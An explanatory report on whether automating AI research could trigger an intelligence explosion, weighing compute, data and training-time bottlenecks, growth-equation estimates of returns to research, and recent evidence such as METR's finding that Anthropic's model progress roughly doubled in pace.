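If AI could do every research task, a laboratory could add as many AI researchers as its computers could run. It would still need compute for experiments, data to train on and time for each training run to finish. Research might go twice as fast or a thousand times as fast, depending on how well extra labour can make up for shortages of these.

### How far labour can replace compute

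Economists study this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weight on labour *L* and compute *K*, it is

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Output is the pace of software progress, and both inputs start at 1. Suppose AI increases labour (*L*) 100-fold while compute (*K*) stays fixed. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, and progress is 10 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*K*), or 2 ÷ 1.01, so progress is only 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of extra labour could make it more than twice as fast.

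| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup with 100 times the labour | Speedup with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the speedup, but the ceiling may be too high to matter at first. With 100 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a speedup not far below that for an elasticity of 1. With a million times the labour, it gives about a fortieth of the speedup. Fixed compute could therefore have little effect early in an acceleration and still stop it later.

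Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two thirds of research spending at leading laboratories goes on compute. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending is a guide to its weight. If compute has two thirds of the weight and the elasticity is 1, multiplying labour by 100 makes progress only 4.6 times faster.

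Most measured elasticities come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. The figure for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which gives a ceiling of five or six. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have used that figure to argue that it would soon stall.

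Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that such figures apply to AI. Economists typically measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have most of. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's best. These are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they don't measure the elasticity for AI research, which Forethought's best guess puts between 0.83 and 1.

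### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company for one year.

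Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more of whatever has become cheaper, and it will switch further if the two inputs can easily replace each other. In the formula above, this means that

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

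If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by about 2 per cent. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, labour easily replaces compute, so limited compute puts no ceiling on research progress.

In another version of the model, research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

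The same spending record supports opposite conclusions. Companies may have bought much more compute per researcher because prices were low, or because larger models required larger experiments. The conclusion depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that the version with large experiments could be badly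 wrong because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

They also checked other choices. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is within the margin of error of 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300, which would still allow an enormous speedup. The estimate for the version with large experiments was at or below zero in all of these checks.

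### Whether small experiments are enough

Those who expect a rapid acceleration think AI systems doing research would learn to need less compute by predicting the behaviour of large models from smaller tests, designing better experiments and stopping failing runs early. Laboratories already use series of small models to predict how well a larger one will do. Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, carried over from small models to large ones.

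Forethought also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near the size of the largest run has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that experiments now called "small" are much larger than they used to be. An experiment on a few hundred H100 chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Laboratories may have managed with relatively fewer large experiments because their medium-sized ones kept growing, and that growth could not continue if compute were fixed.

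Small tests can also make an idea look better or worse than it turns out to be at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Josephson gives the opposite example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem and the technique seemed to offer little. It later became important in large models.

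Better methods might also ease the limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. But the same methods also make its largest model more capable. If experiments must keep pace with that model, each one still needs the same fraction of the laboratory's compute, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. The benefit therefore depends on whether experiments must keep pace with the largest model, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

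Researchers might also find methods that need less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million on more powerful chips for a version of Llama 3.1. But Josephson found that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. His team tested three improvements that do help small models on a small version of GPT-2, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He estimates gains of 10 to 50 times or more from improvements that need large scale, mostly from the Transformer and its derivatives.

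### Improvements that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient at the smallest scale. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

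In experiments with models of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend continued to the scale of a typical large training run of 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as the Transformer. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on reduces the compute needed at that scale by a further factor of 3.7.

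Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale provide 88 per cent of it, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress is perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

If future breakthroughs follow this pattern, a laboratory with fixed compute would have trouble both finding them and benefiting from them. Past software progress may also owe less to researchers than it seems. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a plain Transformer. Some of the apparent stream of discoveries may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones as compute increases. This also weakens Forethought's historical argument, since steady measured progress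 may partly reflect growing training runs.

The study's main weakness is its scale. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the LSTM tests used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the 2023 run. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls extending the results across that gap a heroic extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25 per cent, their two main changes still provided most of the gain. They did not test data quality, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became central to leading models.

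Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern, which is that laboratories found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university groups already do. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, or someone would have found them. Nobody has tested how well a very large AI workforce could search for them.

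Ho and Forethought disagree about how much compute will limit progress, yet their forecasts overlap. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho expects compute to be a serious bottleneck, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software efficiency will rise 100,000-fold within a year once AI research is automated. Forethought doubts that the bottleneck is so strong, and gives a similar outcome a 10 to 40 per cent chance.

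### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current pace of progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts may not fill the gap, because people will struggle to demonstrate work that is beyond them.

Laboratories can already partly replace scarce text with synthetic data, which models generate, and with problems whose answers a computer can check. These substitutes require compute and a supply of well-designed problems. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

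Some synthetic data only helps developers catch up with existing models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without necessarily producing new ones.

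Better data may explain much of recent software progress, and researchers disagree about what that would mean for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill thought it could make one less likely. In his later essay, Ho raised the possibility that AI could drive an explosion just by building better practice environments. Which is right depends on how much of the data AI can make for itself. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering internet text gives a one-time boost, but that laboratories can expand the supply of data for later training more easily and may be able to automate that work.

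Much of AI research can be checked automatically, but checking a result in biology may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data may therefore slow AI's progress less in programming than in fields where checking takes longer, which could include choosing research directions.

### Training time

If each training run takes three months, a laboratory can train at most four new models a year in sequence, however many researchers it has. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion.

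A laboratory could shorten its training runs, but on the same chips a one-month run uses only a third of the compute of a three-month run. To produce an equally good model, the laboratory's methods would have to be three times as efficient. If software efficiency triples every year, that would take a year, or about five weeks if research went ten times faster. Faster research could therefore loosen the time limit, but efficiency gains used to shorten runs cannot also be used to improve the model.

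Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example by giving it more reinforcement learning or better tools. The Epoch AI essay lists estimates that a single such improvement has usually matched the gain from using 5 to 30 times more training compute. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the gain was equivalent to using about ten times more, although these models cost more to run. Nobody knows how far a laboratory could improve one model this way before it needed a new one.

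Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time and compute for experiments as the two main obstacles. It concludes that both would slow progress, but workarounds might still let AI systems create dramatically better successors within months. Some delays would remain even with shorter training runs, because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

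### Which limits apply now

Compute is scarce today, and AI systems that do research add to the demand for it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that is running an agent can't also run an experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that even the compute needed to run AI researchers can become a limit. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient to run, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks and each gets less compute. The paper's model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so it doesn't show how tight those limits would be.

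The world's stock of AI chips is still growing fast, so laboratories don't yet have to work with fixed compute. That growth could slow. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and laboratories may eventually run short of power or money.

The length of training runs also limits progress now, though developers can partly work around it. The shortage of internet text is still mainly a forecast, and it is unclear how well synthetic data will work in fields where results can't be checked automatically.

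The idea that compute puts a low ceiling on progress is also conjecture. A laboratory would benefit from more chips today whether the elasticity were 0.5, 1 or 2, so we can't infer the elasticity from the current shortage.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The answers might not reveal much about how well labour can substitute for compute. If the two have equal weights, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.33 times as fast when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast when it is 1. Few managers could tell those apart, but with a million times the labour, progress would be about twice as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and a thousand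 times as fast at 1.

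## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Each software improvement gives a laboratory more or better automated researchers, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Even with full automation and enough compute, progress speeds up only if the extra research labour outweighs the extra difficulty. Economists describe this balance with an equation, and forecasts of runaway acceleration depend heavily on two of its exponents.

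### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how research makes a whole economy more productive. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is software quality. It doubles when better methods, code or data let a laboratory get the same result with half the compute.
- d*A*/d*t* is how fast software quality is rising.
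- *E* is research labour, from people and AI together.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 0, the same researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

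Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

With a fixed human staff, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, so progress slows whenever β is above 0. Full automation changes this, because better software also increases the labour. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore set *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

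*k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, progress accelerates as software improves. The usual form of this condition is r > 1, where r is λ ÷ β, the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, progress stays at the same pace, and if r is below 1, it slows. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

The assumption that better software brings a proportional increase in research labour is safest for improvements that let AI run on less compute, because a laboratory can then run more AI researchers. Improvements in training instead make each AI researcher more capable, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that labour still rises in proportion to software quality, but they accept that this is questionable.

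### How small differences compound

For their main example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Each time software quality doubles, progress becomes 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. They start from an estimate that software alone now doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. The second doubling would then take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

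With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. The table compares the two cases with one in which the exponents are equal. Nine doublings make software 512 times as good.

| λ | β | r | First doubling (months) | Ninth doubling (months) | All nine doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41 |
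| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 13.6 | 75 |

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it accelerates depends on their difference. Halving both exponents in the first row would leave r at 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The individual exponents are also less certain than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers usually get in one another's way.

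The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in labour when automation arrives. That jump could matter more than r. Suppose that r is 0.8, as in the last row, but automation immediately gives the laboratory ten times as much research labour. Progress would then be 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8), and the nine doublings would take about a year instead of six. Each doubling would still take longer than the one before. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a large burst of progress is still possible if compute doesn't limit it.

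### Where the estimates of r come from

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. In the equation, β is above 0 for those fields.

This doesn't mean that r is below 1. If a product improves at a steady rate and becomes four times as good each time research effort doubles, ideas are getting harder to find, but r is 2. Bloom and colleagues also measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. In an acceleration driven by software alone, labour grows but the equipment stays the same, so r would be lower than an estimate based on total spending.

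The essay *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* questions whether the evidence shows that research as a whole gets harder. When a product becomes too difficult to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on each product would then get harder without research overall getting harder. AI may partly work this way, since reasoning models gave researchers something new to improve after years of work on ordinary language models.

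For AI, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of papers published each year. They then calculated which values of λ and β would fit these counts and existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field.

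The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, is compatible with either a rapid slowdown or a rapid acceleration.

The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not yearly figures. Computer chess has better data because the programs' ratings show their progress over time. Tadepalli lists an estimate of r for chess of 0.83, from Erdil and colleagues (2024). Chess has the best record of these fields, so a central estimate below 1 is a reason for caution, although chess programs may not be a good guide to AI in general.

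Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated that software efficiency tripled each year, while compute grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of spending, produces an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. Both results are too close to the threshold to settle the question.

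### What could bias the estimates

All the AI estimates come from years when laboratories' compute was growing fast. Some of the improvement attributed to researchers may be due to compute, either because it allowed more experiments or because methods such as the Transformer help most in large models. If so, r would be lower for a laboratory that could not add compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest a simple correction. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research and stays fixed, extra labour counts for only a third as much, so r falls to a third of its estimated value. All their central estimates are then below 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, λ would fall from 1.40 to 0.47, and each doubling would take 46 per cent longer than the last instead of 24 per cent less time. The size of the correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which is uncertain.

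Counting papers can make the estimates too high or too low. Language models use residual connections, a technique borrowed largely from computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out the vision research behind this technique, but adding all vision papers would include a lot of irrelevant research. Only the growth rate of research matters, so leaving out a field doesn't bias the estimates if it grows as fast as the fields counted. A measure based only on AI companies probably makes r look too low, because academic research also contributes ideas and has grown more slowly.

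Another problem is that the estimates of r use the compute it takes to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on the size of the AI workforce, and so on the compute it takes to run one. Research effort may reduce these two compute requirements at very different rates.

Estimates of r could be too low. Most leave out gains from further training and better tools after a model's main training run. They also treat a cleverer AI as equivalent to some number of ordinary researchers, which understates its contribution if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could. But if *A* measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, which would lower r.

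Of these biases, the one from compute has the most evidence, including Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Central values of 1.2 to 1.9 are therefore probably too high for a laboratory with fixed compute, but they could be about right or too low if AI learns to do research with much less compute.

### More tasks or cheaper work

The equation treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

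His model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better with the same compute counts as efficiency. Each has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. If capability lags, the tasks left to people slow the rest. If efficiency lags, there is too little AI labour for all the tasks AI can do.

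Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing how fast AI's efficiency has grown with how fast laboratories have added staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and gets a return of 3.45.

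Both estimated returns are above 1, but their 95 per cent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times and counted how often each condition held.

| Result | Share of draws (%) |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49 |
| Only efficiency falls short | 37 |
| Only capability falls short | 7 |
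| Both fall short | 7 |

The 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His finding that acceleration depends heavily on efficiency is more useful. Progress accelerated in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. On this account, how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run matters most, although public debate is mostly about what AI can do.

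Capability may not be so far above the threshold. METR's tasks have clear scores, and agents do much worse at research without them. METR also chose the tasks for testing, so their lengths may differ from those of laboratory work. The efficiency return of 1.07 may also be too high, because Tadepalli divides by the growth in staff alone. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's combined growth in staff and compute would lower it to 0.8.

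### How close AI is to the threshold

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of it. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort
- how much more capable AI becomes for a given improvement in software efficiency
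- how much research effort rises for a given increase in AI's capability

If the product is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. They put the first quantity, r, at 1. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent.

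They estimate that the actual figure has been no more than about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped programmers up. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by 9 per cent. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview and is probably too high. If staff became only twice as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 4 per cent. Research effort would have risen by less than productivity, because it also depends on compute.

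However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to four times. Each of the later points would then have been worth 15 per cent, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing, and Chan and colleagues expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, describe the calculation as a "very loose" first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

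Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily, because AI is likely to improve some parts of training much more than others. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, for instance, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Once AI has made the large gains in the parts it is good at improving, the other parts will limit overall progress. Faster software progress could also make AI better at optimising programs, where a computer can check the results, without making it much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

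### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to a stronger one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the software loop with others. Better software helps researchers design hardware, better hardware helps them improve software, and a richer economy pays for more of both.

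Suppose, for example, that a 1 per cent improvement in software makes further software progress 0.8 per cent faster, and that hardware improvements speed up hardware progress by the same amount. Because 0.8 is less than 1, each loop would slow down if it ran alone. But if a 1 per cent improvement in either one also makes progress in the other 0.3 per cent faster, then improving both by 1 per cent makes progress in each 1.1 per cent faster, and the combined loop accelerates.

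Davidson and colleagues derive a general form of this condition for any number of linked sectors. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, they assume that AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Economic growth in the model then becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't prevent this if AI takes over the others fast enough.

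If r were below 1 for software alone, an explosion would therefore still be possible, but it would arrive more slowly because it would depend on the physical economy. The simulation shows that a fairly small amount of automation outside software could be enough in principle, but the six-year figure depends on everything else in the model, including how quickly the economy can turn income into chips.

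### Whether research can keep getting faster

When r is above 1, the basic equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling times shrink so quickly that all of them would fit into about 19 months. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and the equations may fail when research labour grows a thousandfold.

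One thing the Jones equation leaves out is a limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even an infinite number of Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell proposes an equation in which the benefit of extra research effort depends on how good the software already is. In a simple version, adding researchers increases the growth rate only up to a ceiling, so a sudden, enormous increase in labour does not produce the instant leap that the Jones equation predicts. But Trammell's equation is harder to fit to data, so it is unclear how high the ceiling would be.

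The basic equation also leaves out the time it takes to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time. It treats every discovery as if it improved the whole AI workforce at once. Ord proves that if each round takes at least some fixed amount of time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gain from each round. Only a finite number of rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

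Growth can become infinite only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If they take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. In practice, the rounds would eventually stop getting shorter, because training a model or building a chip always takes some time.

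The delay matters even over a finite number of doublings. Suppose the laboratory in Chan and colleagues' example can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months, so discoveries made in between don't speed up research until the next upgrade. Nine doublings then take about 27 months instead of 17. Progress still accelerates dramatically and would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. Improvements that don't require a new model would avoid some of the delay.

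Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. At first, AI progresses exponentially at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement becomes shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and progress then levels off as AI approaches some limit. Rising growth rates, such as 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent after that, are therefore not evidence that growth will become infinite.

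How far the process could go before levelling off is even less certain than r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient after full automation. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example need a 512-fold improvement, far less than even the low end of that range. But if the limit were a thousandfold, progress would level off soon after it became ten times as fast.

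## Whether AI progress has sped up

The growth equations predict how fast AI should progress once AI does the research. Researchers can also measure the pace by checking whether new models gain ability faster than earlier ones did. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speedup in its own progress. Both could be right, since one company can speed up while another does not. Even a clear doubling would not prove that AI caused the speedup, because a new training method or a larger staff could have the same effect.

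### The break of 2024

A single benchmark is a poor measure of several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics from this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

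In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in both indexes, METR's time horizon and a third index based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a particular date. To test the curves, it fitted them using only earlier models and checked how well they predicted the results of models from the following six months.

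Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data are consistent with either a single speedup or a continuing one.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

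AI assistance probably did not cause this first acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not yet good enough to help much with research. Epoch AI credits reasoning models, but it can't tell which part of the change mattered most, because developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they let models work longer on each answer.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of a later acceleration comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to go public. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR accepted free use of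 Anthropic's models but no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. "Twice as fast" means that two years of progress at the old rate now takes one year. If a laboratory's software and hardware together used to improve 12-fold a year, they would now improve 144-fold a year.

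The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

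The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate depends on this assumption because the units are arbitrary. The harder the analyst assumes the newest benchmarks are compared with the old ones, the more points a model gains by solving them. Anthropic's models now get most questions right on many of the benchmarks, so few hard questions remain to show which assumption is right.

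When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 overstates the speedup, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would mean 1.4 understates it.

Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. dprkay still thinks a jump explains part of the rise. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, Anthropic's previous best, and the data also fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

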